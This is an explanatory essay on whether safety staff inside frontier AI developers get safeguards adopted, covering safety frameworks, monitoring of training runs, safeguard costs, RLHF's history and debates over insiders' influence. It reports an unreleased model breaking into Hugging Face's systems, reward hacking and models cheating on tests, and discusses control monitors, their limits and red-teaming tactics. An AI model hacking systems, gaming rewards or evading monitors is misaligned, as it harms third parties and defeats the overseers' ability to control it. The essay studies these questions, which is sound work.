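# Safety researchers inside frontier AI companies: do they get safeguards adopted without legal mandates?

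## How safety work is organised inside frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies employ people whose main job is safety. Some research alignment, which means making a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Others test models for dangerous abilities, build safeguards, or review plans for training and release. People who worry about AI risk have argued for years over whether these staff get companies to adopt safeguards that the law doesn't require.

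AI developers don't have to use the safety methods that researchers publish. If a university group shows that a new kind of monitoring catches models cheating on their tasks, a developer can cite and praise the paper, then train its next model exactly as before. California and the European Union require large developers to document how they manage severe risks, and OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for both, but no law prescribes a particular alignment method. Government experts mostly advise. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute set out the practices it thinks developers most urgently need, and added that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

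One proposed way to get safeguards adopted without legal mandates is for AI developers to employ the researchers who invent them. A researcher who works alongside the training team on unreleased models may get a method used where an outsider could only recommend it. How well this can work depends on what safety staff do day to day and who makes the final decisions.

### From pretraining to release

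In pretraining, a model acquires general knowledge and skill by predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous body of data. There is little behaviour to correct yet, so much of the safety work is preparation. Security staff protect the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. Others write threat models, which describe how someone might use the finished system to cause harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to start building safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a danger threshold, before any formal finding that it has. Preparation can also delay pretraining. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, postponed the start for the company's next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training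 To Boost Safety and Security*.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The developer sets the model tasks, scores its outputs or actions, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Most of the alignment work happens at this stage, because poorly designed scoring reinforces the wrong behaviour. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns high scores without achieving what the task's designers intended. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes improving the models that do the scoring, so that they detect and discourage unsafe behaviour. It also describes training models to be honest about what they have done and what they can do.

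Safety staff also monitor the run while it is in progress. At OpenAI, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The investigators check the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

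Before release, the company's own employees begin to use the model, often as an agent that writes code or runs experiments with access to internal systems. Outsiders tend to overlook this stage, but a model with broad access can do damage before any customer uses it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access and used the failures to write new tests. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI was treating internal deployment as a stage with its own safety work, in which it tested alignment and monitored behaviour closely. This stage falls between research, when models are contained in sandboxes (sealed computing environments), and release, after which the work is to protect against misuse.

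Before release, evaluators measure what a model could do for someone who wanted to cause harm. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers, and its safety reviewers can ask for deeper studies, including laboratory trials and expert assessments. Its 2025 biological weapons tests followed the process from the idea through acquiring, growing and formulating an agent to releasing it. The evaluators use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what an attacker could extract if the refusals failed, and they treat any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Red-teamers attack the safeguards with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning. Most of this testing still happens inside the companies, Kumari reported in November 2026 in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

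### Who decides

A safety framework is a developer's own policy linking dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it promises to have in place. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that speeds up AI research, with two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical when it opens a new route to such harm with no ready precedent. Adequate safeguards must be in place before a High model is released and while a Critical model is being developed, even if the company never plans to sell it. In September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time because it could find and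 exploit unknown security flaws.

Two reports inform OpenAI's decision on a launch. The Capabilities Report contains the test results. The Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could still occur, the protections against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or narrower conditions of release. OpenAI's leadership then approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

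A safety researcher at OpenAI influences a launch mainly by supplying evidence. The findings go to a committee of leaders, which advises executives who may overrule it. OpenAI also wants the committee to keep any further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", provided they reduce the severe risk, which favours fixes that don't delay the launch. However, the same framework lets any employee report a suspected violation and request a summary of the test results and the committee's recommendation. The on-call rule for training runs gives staff more direct power, since the people who answer an alarm are supposed to stop the work themselves. But this power covers stopping a workload for a few hours, which is a much smaller step than stopping a product.

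Job titles are a poor guide to who has this influence. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness whose duties included setting risk thresholds and deciding when a model needed more safeguards (SiliconANGLE, 2025). By mid-August 2026 the company had dissolved the Preparedness team and given its duties to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). OpenAI also said that month that it was rewriting its safety framework, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

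The public sees this process through the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. OpenAI has promised to publish its preparedness findings and its reasons for deploying with every frontier release, though it may redact or summarise them. A developer can publish a system card without disclosing what its safety staff recommended or whether anyone overruled them.

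Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to publishing Risk Reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models together. The policy also gives a role to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and elect part of its board. Since April 2026, the Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report and can approve the company's choice of reviewer, and it receives regular briefings, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026).

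The two frameworks also differ on how the company may respond when a rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards. OpenAI may lower its own safeguards if it confirms that the rival's model is comparably dangerous. It must judge that doing so adds no meaningful risk overall, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic may also weigh marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what others have already released. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that both the board and the Trust must approve any decision to proceed that rests partly on that reasoning. A company is most tempted to drop an expensive safeguard when its competitors have none, and in that case Anthropic brings in people who do not profit from the launch. They still act under a policy that Anthropic wrote and has revised several times in 2026 alone.

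### What counts as adoption

Companies announce a great deal of safety work, and it helps to separate publishing a method from relying on it. Adoption has four steps:

1. **Existence.** Someone has invented the method and shown that it works somewhere.
2. **Trial.** The developer tries it on one of its own models.
3. **Condition.** The developer makes it a condition of training or release, so that work stops without it.
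4. **Retention.** The developer keeps the condition once it becomes expensive.

OpenAI had monitored its internal coding agents and frontier RL runs for some time, but it did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model that was being tested without monitoring broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had no rule that would have required monitoring in this case.

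By 18 August 2026, after the public break-in, OpenAI required monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at or above the capability of its Sol model, and for every use of Astra with tools. Monitoring thus became a condition of this work. The rule is much weaker evidence of safety staff's influence, because the break-in may have persuaded executives whether or not their researchers had long been making the same case. Keeping the rule is a harder test than adopting it, and little time has passed since it was introduced.

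Other methods have not been adopted as fully. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argues that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to operate, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and says it is working on a framework to codify the practice. Until it does, the documentation is a recommendation, not a condition of continuing training.

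### What a safeguard costs

Whether a developer keeps a safeguard depends on its safety cost, also called the alignment tax, which is the computing power, time, revenue or capability the developer gives up to use it. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference computing it monitors, where inference means running a model to produce outputs. The company says the figure varies a good deal between workloads. Constantin overstates the overhead by describing it as a fifth of the machine.

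As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer plans 60 days of RL on 10,000 chips, or 600,000 chip-days. Inference, as the model attempts its tasks, uses 60% of that, and updating the weights uses the rest. Monitoring all the inference would take another 20% of its 360,000 chip-days, or 72,000, which makes the run 12% larger. The run would then take about 67 days on the same chips, or the developer would need another 1,200 chips to finish on time. If only half the inference involves tools and needs monitoring, the extra compute halves.

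Suppose the developer also pauses the run for two weeks, as long as OpenAI paused RL training in the summer of 2026 for models it meant to deploy. If the chips stood idle, the pause would waste 140,000 chip-days, almost twice the compute used for monitoring. A sensible developer would avoid most of that waste by giving the chips other work, but the pause would still delay the run by 14 days. With monitoring and the pause, the run would end on about day 81 instead of day 60. Buying more chips would not shorten the pause, because its purpose is to let people examine what has gone wrong.

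Delay is thus a separate burden on developers, and several recent proposals involve only delay. Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day wait before it uses a significantly more capable model to help improve later ones, and Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a similar scheme, in which developers would register each version of a model with an auditor and use it only for safety testing for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90. Training could continue in the meantime. The developer's main loss would be the use of its best model in its own research, which is a heavy loss for a company that relies on its models to build their successors.

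Staff also cost money, and how a company assigns them is an early sign of what it takes seriously. Around the start of December 2026, Anthropic announced that it had moved more than 100 additional employees towards alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, Asianet Newsable reported. The figure doesn't show the total size of Anthropic's safety staff or their share of its computing power, so it is hard to judge how large a shift this was.

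## The case for putting safety researchers inside the developers

Before an outsider's safety method can reach a frontier model, someone at the company has to read the work, judge it good enough to change what they are doing, and then make the change. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab*, a forum post by a researcher named Bilal who was about to join a developer's safety team, describes a much shorter process for employees, whose managers are responsible for convincing the people who run the training. Bilal warns that managers can't always be relied on to succeed. Still, if powerful AI is only a few years away, outside ideas may not arrive in time, so each step an employee can skip matters a good deal.

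This direct-use argument is the core of the case for working inside, but several other advantages support it. The most obvious is that employees can study models nobody outside has seen. Bilal says this access benefits research on tests for dangerous abilities, "model organisms" (models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can try out fixes), and methods for supervising systems that are better at a task than their supervisors. When OpenAI's staff found new kinds of failure in its model for long tasks, outside researchers could learn of them only once the company chose to write them up.

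People who have worked at the companies disagree about how much the computing infrastructure helps. One of them, commenting on Bilal's post, said that it allows bigger experiments but makes small ones more annoying, and that the most productive approach is often to avoid the company's own software. Another replied that researchers at these companies also run more small experiments, because each has so much computing power. This commenter recalled that some teams at Microsoft had the equivalent of about two V100s (a data-centre chip from 2017), less than a student can rent. Both accepted that the companies have more computing power and more top researchers, and the first added that insiders know a lot that nobody has published. That unpublished knowledge is probably the hardest advantage to replace, because a well-funded outside group can rent chips but can't look up how a company trained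 its newest model.

Insiders can also build a method into the training process, whereas outsiders can usually test only the finished product. On its alignment research blog, Anthropic has published a plan that depends on this. Staff would audit a model at several points during training, using unusual prompts and tools that examine its internal workings. If they found signs of misalignment, they would look quickly for the cause, rewind the fine-tuning (the later stage of training, which shapes behaviour) as far as necessary, and try again. If the same failures kept coming back, they would change plans or try to explain why alignment looked intractable. Outsiders cannot do this, because it requires saved copies of the partly trained model and permission to discard some of the training.

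An employee who knows the test results can also object before a launch, while an outside critic usually hears about the problem afterwards. Bilal is cautious about this advantage and expects a newcomer to shift a team's views more easily than a company's. The post's example of staff power is the crisis of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and employees' support helped bring him back. Staff can move a company when they act together and it can't do without them. But these employees used their leverage to restore a chief executive, which is weak evidence of whether they would use it to keep a safeguard.

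Finally, safety researchers inside a company don't need to wait for legislation. A company can change its training rules in weeks, as OpenAI did when it extended monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in, and it can change them again when a better method appears. Companies also copy each other, so if one developer's safety staff get a practice written down, competitors may adopt it without a legal mandate. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar frameworks over the following year.

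### People who made the choice

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he was changing jobs after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the foundation, had joined Anthropic earlier that year. Carlsmith went to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, and the document that specifies it. That document is used in training, so his work feeds directly into the model, whereas a researcher who invents a monitoring technique must still persuade engineers to run it.

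An unsigned summary of Carlsmith's essay reports that he believes, with explicit uncertainty, that working inside a frontier developer may now be his best way to improve AI safety. He still thinks the technology carries substantial existential risk and supports restraint in building more capable systems. His case for joining therefore depends on the narrower claim that one piece of the work will go better with him there, not on the company's whole enterprise being safe. Carlsmith also concedes some continuing risk that owning Anthropic shares will distort his incentives, and says he will try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave.

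A commenter on Bilal's post defended joining by describing what happens when a safety-minded candidate turns down an offer. The company hires the next person on its list, who probably cares less about safety. The candidate looks for a grant instead, but money for safety research is short, so either that candidate or someone else goes unfunded and the field loses a concerned researcher. The commenter expects ordinary peer pressure at the company to change a safety-minded hire's beliefs, but thinks the hire will also change the company's beliefs a little, with a positive effect overall.

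That last step is a guess, and the argument depends heavily on funding being scarce. Another commenter on the same post described funding as abundant. If a good researcher can get a grant, declining the offer no longer removes anyone from the field, and the choice is between two useful jobs. Bilal also points out that many of the most promising research programmes began outside the companies and reached them later. For example, the nonprofit Redwood Research pioneered AI control, the study of how to prevent a model from causing harm even if it is trying to. This history supports outside research, but it also gives insiders a role, since someone at the company has to recognise a good outside idea and integrate it.

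### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Supporters of placing safety researchers inside AI companies have a major precedent in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which began as alignment research and became a standard part of how companies train chatbots.

Many goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down as scoring rules. To get around this, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind replaced the written rule with human judgements in their 2017 paper, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. They showed a person two short video clips of a simulated agent and asked which came closer to the goal. They then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices, and rewarded the agent according to the predictions.

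Suppose the reward model gives clip A a total score of a and clip B a total score of b. It then predicts that a person will prefer A with probability e^a / (e^a + e^b). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the choices people made. With about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without having to define a backflip in code.

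An OpenAI team that included Christiano applied the method to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). The models trained to summarise text mostly copied whole sentences from the original, apparently because the people judging the summaries relied on quick rules of thumb. A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI researchers reported that their models wrote summaries of Reddit posts that people preferred to the posters' own.

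InstructGPT came next. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). GPT-3, the company's main language model at the time, had learned to continue text, so it might respond to a question with more questions. The team first had contractors write good responses, which the model learned to imitate. Contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs from best to worst, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings and used it for reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its paying developers in January 2022. That November it released ChatGPT, trained with the same method but slightly different data collection.

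The method took about five and a half years to get from a simulated backflip to a mass-market product. Christiano is an author of all four papers, and Leike, who was at DeepMind in 2017, had moved to OpenAI by the time of InstructGPT. As the direct-use argument predicts, the people who worked out the method were on hand to adapt it as the models changed.

The obvious objection is that RLHF spread because it made the products better. Customers want a model that answers their questions, and a company selling one would have looked for a way to make it do so whether or not it employed anyone who worried about AI risk. In 2021, Google researchers were already getting models to follow instructions by fine-tuning them on large collections of worked tasks, and they presented the result as a gain in capability. OpenAI's safety researchers may have determined when the improvement arrived and what form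 it took, but chatbots would very likely be answering questions by now without them. Some people who worry about AI risk think the researchers' work on RLHF was counterproductive, because a more useful product attracted money and shortened the time available to solve harder safety problems.

The small amount of extra computing needed also supports this case. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the reinforcement learning stage for their largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, where one such unit is a day's work for a machine doing a million billion operations a second. Training GPT-3 had used 3,640, so the safeguard, if it is one, added less than 2%. It initially made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation, and the team changed the training to recover most of the loss. They reasoned that people will choose an unaligned model if the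 aligned one is less capable, which applies well beyond their own model.

RLHF easily reached regular use, but it hasn't been tested on the last of the four steps of adoption, keeping a method after it has become expensive, because it has earned the companies many times what it cost. The precedent is good evidence that insiders can carry a method from a paper into a product, but it doesn't show whether they can when the method doesn't improve the product.

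Something similar may be happening with reward hacking. A coding model that cheats on its tests is a safety concern, but it is also a bad coding model, so capability teams have their own reasons to fix it. Schoen argues in *Bronson Schoen's Shortform* that safety-minded employees should concentrate on work that capability teams won't do anyway, and that prospective employees should ask whether they will be able to do such work. Schoen expects capability teams to keep adjusting the training tasks and the behaviour they can observe. Research limited to this could leave a model that still cheats where nobody can observe it.

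### Ten people on the inside

Executives willingly backed RLHF. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has asked what safety staff could do at a company that doesn't much want them. His *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025), developed partly in conversation with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, sorts the possible situations by how much a developer is willing to do about misaligned AI.

Shlegeris calls the most cautious scenario the safety case regime, where the developer wants less than a 1% chance that its models escape in the first year of use, and less than 5% even if a model tries quite hard to get round the safeguards. He doubts that competition will let companies hold themselves to this. He thinks a rushed but reasonable developer, which would like to be careful but doesn't have the time, is more likely. A rushed and unreasonable developer would be worse, because it is bad at safety measures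 and unwilling to put much effort into them. He also considers an existential war, in which a country's leaders would be as unhappy to lose to the enemy as to lose control to AI, and would accept enormous risks. Greenblatt (2025) later drew up a similar ranking in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, from a decade of internationally coordinated safety work in Plan A to Plan D, where a small team inside the company has limited computing power and almost no institutional support.

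In Shlegeris's scenario, ten people work for a rushed and unreasonable developer. The company claims to care about AI risk in general but doesn't take misalignment seriously, especially the possibility that a model might deliberately scheme against its developers. He imagines that, as at many startups, people there can mostly do what they take the initiative to do, so the ten have some freedom, though very little political capital. The company keeps them mainly because firing them would be more trouble than letting them continue.

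Any safety measure they introduce must therefore use few resources, because they have little to work with, which Shlegeris sometimes imagines as 3% of the company's computing power. It must also be very easy for colleagues to accommodate, because the company will roll it back if it makes somebody else's work harder. The ten can build something as complicated as they like for their own use, but anything that affects another team has to be simple. This has made Shlegeris more enthusiastic about control techniques that keep the complexity within a single team. He would also have the ten gather concrete evidence of risk, to make the company more willing to act, and do alignment research aimed at producing a model they would be as comfortable as possible trusting with later decisions.

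### The dispute in the comments

A commenter named Zac replied that Shlegeris "far overestimates the influence and resources" that such staff would have. Much of the argument was then about the 3%. The commenter who had persuaded Shlegeris to use that figure, perhaps Greenblatt, started from headcount, where ten researchers out of about a thousand is 1%. This commenter argued that the ten could get more than their share because some of what they want is clearly reasonable and useful for other purposes too, such as monitoring how staff use the models or fine-tuning a model to give forecasts and advice.

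Rohin, very probably Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, also started from 1% but lowered his estimate to about 0.3%, or perhaps 1% for an unusually well-chosen group. He reasoned that safety researchers don't need unusual amounts of computing power, and that their projects must be worth less to the company than other researchers' work, or the others would already be doing them. Another commenter, unidentified in the thread, thought 3% of a frontier company's computing budget was a huge amount, probably more than OpenAI's promise of 20% for alignment, which covered only the computing power it had secured when it made the pledge. The commenter doubted that a careless company in a hurry would spend that much on a subject it didn't care about.

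The difference matters if the ten want to monitor the company's models. Take the invented training run from the discussion of costs above, which uses 600,000 chip-days and would need 72,000 more to monitor all of the model's activity at OpenAI's estimated rate. Suppose the ten get computing equal to some percentage of that run and spend all of it on monitoring. With 3% they have 18,000 chip-days and can check a quarter of the activity. With 1% they can check a twelfth, and with 0.3% a fortieth. They could use monitors that need less computing, or choose carefully what to check, but at the low end they would still check only a sample. Rohin himself didn't think the number mattered much, because he believes a team can do useful safety work with 0.3%.

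Shah mainly objected to the idea of a measure that bothers nobody. He wrote that there are "approximately zero useful things" that leave everyone else's work as easy as before, and that outsiders underestimate how complicated these companies and their systems are. Discussing Google's Gemini models in a later interview with Robert Wiblin, he made the related point that a developer must produce a single set of weights that satisfies perhaps a hundred constraints, and a change meant to improve one, such as safety, will affect others in ways nobody anticipated. The unidentified commenter agreed with Shah's objection and gave an engineer's reason. In a hurried company things only just work, people have moved on to the next task, and anyone who wants to change something must offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it.

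Someone replied that Rohin was generalising too much from Google, whose production systems are more complicated than most, and that the ten would mostly be dealing with models used inside the company. Rohin had by then edited his comment to make one exception for asynchronous monitoring of internal use, in which the ten would check records of what a model had done instead of holding up each action for approval. He expected this to make some colleagues' work only a little harder, especially if the same analysis also gave the company information it wanted.

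This narrows the dispute, since monitoring that one team runs on its own is close to what Shlegeris had in mind. Such monitoring is a modest safeguard, because a monitor that reads the records afterwards can discover that a model has broken out of its test environment but can't stop the first harmful action. OpenAI's monitoring rule of August 2026 goes much further than anything the ten could impose, and the company adopted it only after the Hugging Face break-in.

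Other commenters thought that even measures that require few resources could fail. The company might restrict the flow of information between teams, so that the ten could no longer see the risky work. It might decide that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble, and stop hiring them. Or, once AI had automated most of the research, a handful of trusted people might run the important project in secret. Rohin replied that no one needs to restrict information on purpose, because communication is poor by default in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people. He had already counted the need to pester colleagues for information as one of the drawbacks.

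Shlegeris proposes to offset the weakness of the ten by having people outside the company do much of their work. He expects that in the dangerous period many more people concerned about catastrophic risk will be outside the careless company than inside it, and they could prepare techniques that the ten could install on a small budget. He suggests that if one irresponsible company were well ahead, its more responsible competitors should perhaps prioritize safety research the leader could import over reducing the risks of their own models. The ten would need enough skill to install the work and enough political sense to keep it running. Zac and Rohin both doubted that ten safety researchers picked at random would have it, and a reply in the thread conceded that at least some of the ten would need "serious hustle and political savvy", which is unusual in the field.

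Shlegeris also wrote that having ten such people at a company is much better than having none, and that he usually advises safety staff against leaving a company that has very few of them, though it depends on their skills. He doesn't apply this to Anthropic, where many people would try to implement reasonable safety techniques anyway and one more adds much less, although it may still be a good place to do research that other companies can use. His advice can conflict with the direct-use argument, because the companies with the fewest safety staff may also be the least willing to listen to them. A researcher choosing between companies has to guess how much a reluctant one would let one more person do. One commenter asked whether the easy things a person could do at such a company without antagonizing anyone would be worth more than that person's work at another company, and said that the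 answer depends on the person.

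## The case against working inside

The argument for joining a developer assumes that one more safety researcher makes the company at least slightly safer. Some people who worry just as much about AI think the researcher does harm, or does no good and gives up better work elsewhere. In *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab*, Joe Rogero (2025) wrote that several promising software engineers had asked him whether to take such a job, and that he always says no. Rogero works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its view that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably kill everyone. He thinks that no developer is on course to align such a system, and that helping to bring it closer is therefore a grave mistake. Someone more hopeful about alignment could accept his whole account of life inside the companies and still take the job.

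### Safety work that improves the product

Rogero objects mainly that much of what safety teams do also improves the next model. RLHF made chatbots marketable. Scalable oversight, which studies how to supervise systems that outperform their supervisors, depends in his view on building AIs as good as human researchers before anyone knows how to align them. Interpretability, which examines a model's internal workings, may help engineers train models more efficiently. He credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with landmark safety research, but companies put far more effort into making their models powerful, and he expects them to use any safety result for that purpose if they can.

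The forum writer Remmelt (2024) adds in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that a safety researcher who studies a dangerous ability may give colleagues the idea of building it. Safety work can also remove a reason for holding a product back. The forum post *When is AI safety research harmful* gives the example of a house-cleaning robot that no company could sell at a profit because it occasionally kills babies. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that alignment problems may slow capability development, because developers can't make good use of an uncontrollable system for automated research. If so, staff who solve those problems also let the company speed up again.

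The best reply is that many safety methods don't improve the product, and some make it slightly worse. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding synthetic text to a model's training data to improve its later behaviour, and reports a marginal effect on general capabilities. Rogero wrote in a comment that he supports many forms of alignment work and expects many of them to advance capabilities very little. So the dispute is about which methods companies will adopt. *Alignment Pretraining* also says that developers are more likely to implement techniques that are simple and reduce capabilities only a little. If so, they will most want to adopt methods that improve the product, which are the ones Rogero worries about.

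One commenter on Rogero's essay said that if the companies have even a 20% chance of building an aligned superintelligence, a person who raised it to 20.01% would have accomplished something incredible. Another said that if nonprofit researchers had an 80% chance of solving the problem given enough time, an insider who made that gain would do net harm if the work also sped up AI enough to cut the nonprofits' chance by 0.0025 percentage points.

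The commenter didn't show the working, but the figure is right if the two efforts are independent and only one has to succeed. Improving the company's chance of success helps only when the nonprofits fail, which happens 20% of the time, so adding 0.01 to it raises the overall chance by 0.002. Lowering the nonprofits' chance hurts only when the company fails, which happens 80% of the time, so subtracting 0.0025 from it lowers the overall chance by the same 0.002. The assumption that the nonprofits can succeed alone is doubtful. Another commenter objected, as the direct-use argument would, that somebody inside has to apply their solution. Rogero thinks capability staff could follow a good manual if outsiders wrote one. If he is wrong, the nonprofits' 80% depends partly on insiders.

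The nearest thing to a measurement is *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study of safety benchmarks. The researchers gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, based on a dozen general tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then compared the models' ranking on each safety benchmark with their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings, and a negative one would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on safety. Pairs of ordinary capability tests correlated at 67.5% on average, and the researchers counted anything below 40% as low.

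| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages (a test for oversight research) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
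| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |

A company could therefore report progress on several "safety" benchmarks by training a bigger model, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. But the table suggests that capability affects safety scores, which doesn't show that safety staff speed up capabilities. The last three rows also describe problems that more capability doesn't solve, at least in models from 2024 and earlier, so safety researchers still have work to do on them.

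To test Rogero's claim directly, a company would train the same model with and without a safety team's method, using the same computing power, and compare the two versions' general ability. The test would also need an estimate of how soon the capability teams would have found the method anyway. OpenAI's comparison of InstructGPT with GPT-3 did part of the first step for one method, RLHF. Published studies that do either step for a safety team's work as a whole are hard to find, so RLHF is a very good example of the claim, but there is little other evidence for it.

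A related worry is that a developer who can control a model precisely can also use it to do harm. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that alignment methods can be used this way, but opposes halting the research, partly because badly aligned chatbots have already been linked to suicides. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) calls it "a contingent empirical question" whether alignment work will increase misuse. It suggests that researchers favour methods that don't give the developer fine-grained control of a model's behaviour, and that technical papers include a short assessment of how irresponsible users could exploit the results.

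### Perceived safety and the demand for restrictions

Remmelt's most distinctive argument is that a well-known safety team reassures people outside the company. AI developers need investors, customers, recruits and tolerant regulators, but few of these people can examine a model themselves, so they judge its safety largely from what they read and hear. Reassuring them helps the company recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and sell its products.

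Remmelt also believes that nobody can make a general-purpose model reliably safe while companies enlarge their models at the present pace, because there are too many uses and situations to check. Engineers make cars and medical devices safe partly by restricting their uses, but AI developers want to sell one system for everything. If Remmelt is right, a safety team makes the company look safer but barely reduces the danger. People who feel reassured then stop pressing for limits on AI development that Remmelt thinks would help far more than the research.

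Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who took up the argument in the comments, restated it in a form that Remmelt accepted. Cotton-Barratt agreed that the conclusion follows from the premises but doubted the premises. He thought control methods or rough alignment techniques might keep AI systems safe long enough for them to do important work, including safety research. He also thought that a company is likely to take warning signs more seriously if it employs people who worry about large risks, and that safety staff's tests for dangerous capabilities might make a company look less safe at a useful moment. OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that a model had reached its Critical threshold is arguably an example. Remmelt had already called such testing "great marketing", because it shows clients and governments how powerful the product may become.

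Cotton-Barratt's strongest point was that investors and regulators probably can't distinguish an excellent safety team from a mediocre one. If so, a good researcher who joins an existing team improves actual safety but hardly changes perceived safety, which reverses Remmelt's conclusion for most individual applicants. Remmelt called this a fair argument. The argument is weaker for a famous recruit, whose arrival makes the news, or for the first few people on a new team.

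In a comment on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Remmelt gave an answer that partly avoids this problem. He said that treating the choice as an individual one is too limiting. If career advisers and other organisations together stopped recommending these jobs and said why, a whole community might conclude that it should restrict the companies. This is an argument for a boycott, and it gives a single applicant little guidance on what to do if nobody else joins in.

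Derek Shiller raised an uncomfortable implication of the case against working inside by asking whether it would be better if no one at these companies worked on safety. Remmelt welcomed work that narrows what the models are for, but preferred that the companies leave near-ceremonial safety jobs empty and admit they were racing ahead recklessly. Cotton-Barratt wanted a much stronger argument before believing that companies should spend less on safety.

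A survey experiment could test the central step. Researchers would tell some people, but not others, about a company's safety team, then ask both groups how strictly the government should regulate the company. Legislators and their staff would be better subjects, because their opinions matter more here. Remmelt relied on a comparison with the tobacco, drug and oil industries, which have hidden the harm their products do. The comparison makes the mechanism believable, but doesn't show how large the effect is for AI, or whether it outweighs the safety work itself. Developers can cite their safety teams when they oppose a bill, but a legislator may have had other reasons to vote against it.

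### What the company does to the employee

Bilal and Carlsmith both acknowledged that working for a developer might change their views. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks it will. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025), she dismissed the idea that one altruistic employee could influence a company of a thousand people that has duties to investors and is racing its competitors, writing that "the influence goes entirely the other way".

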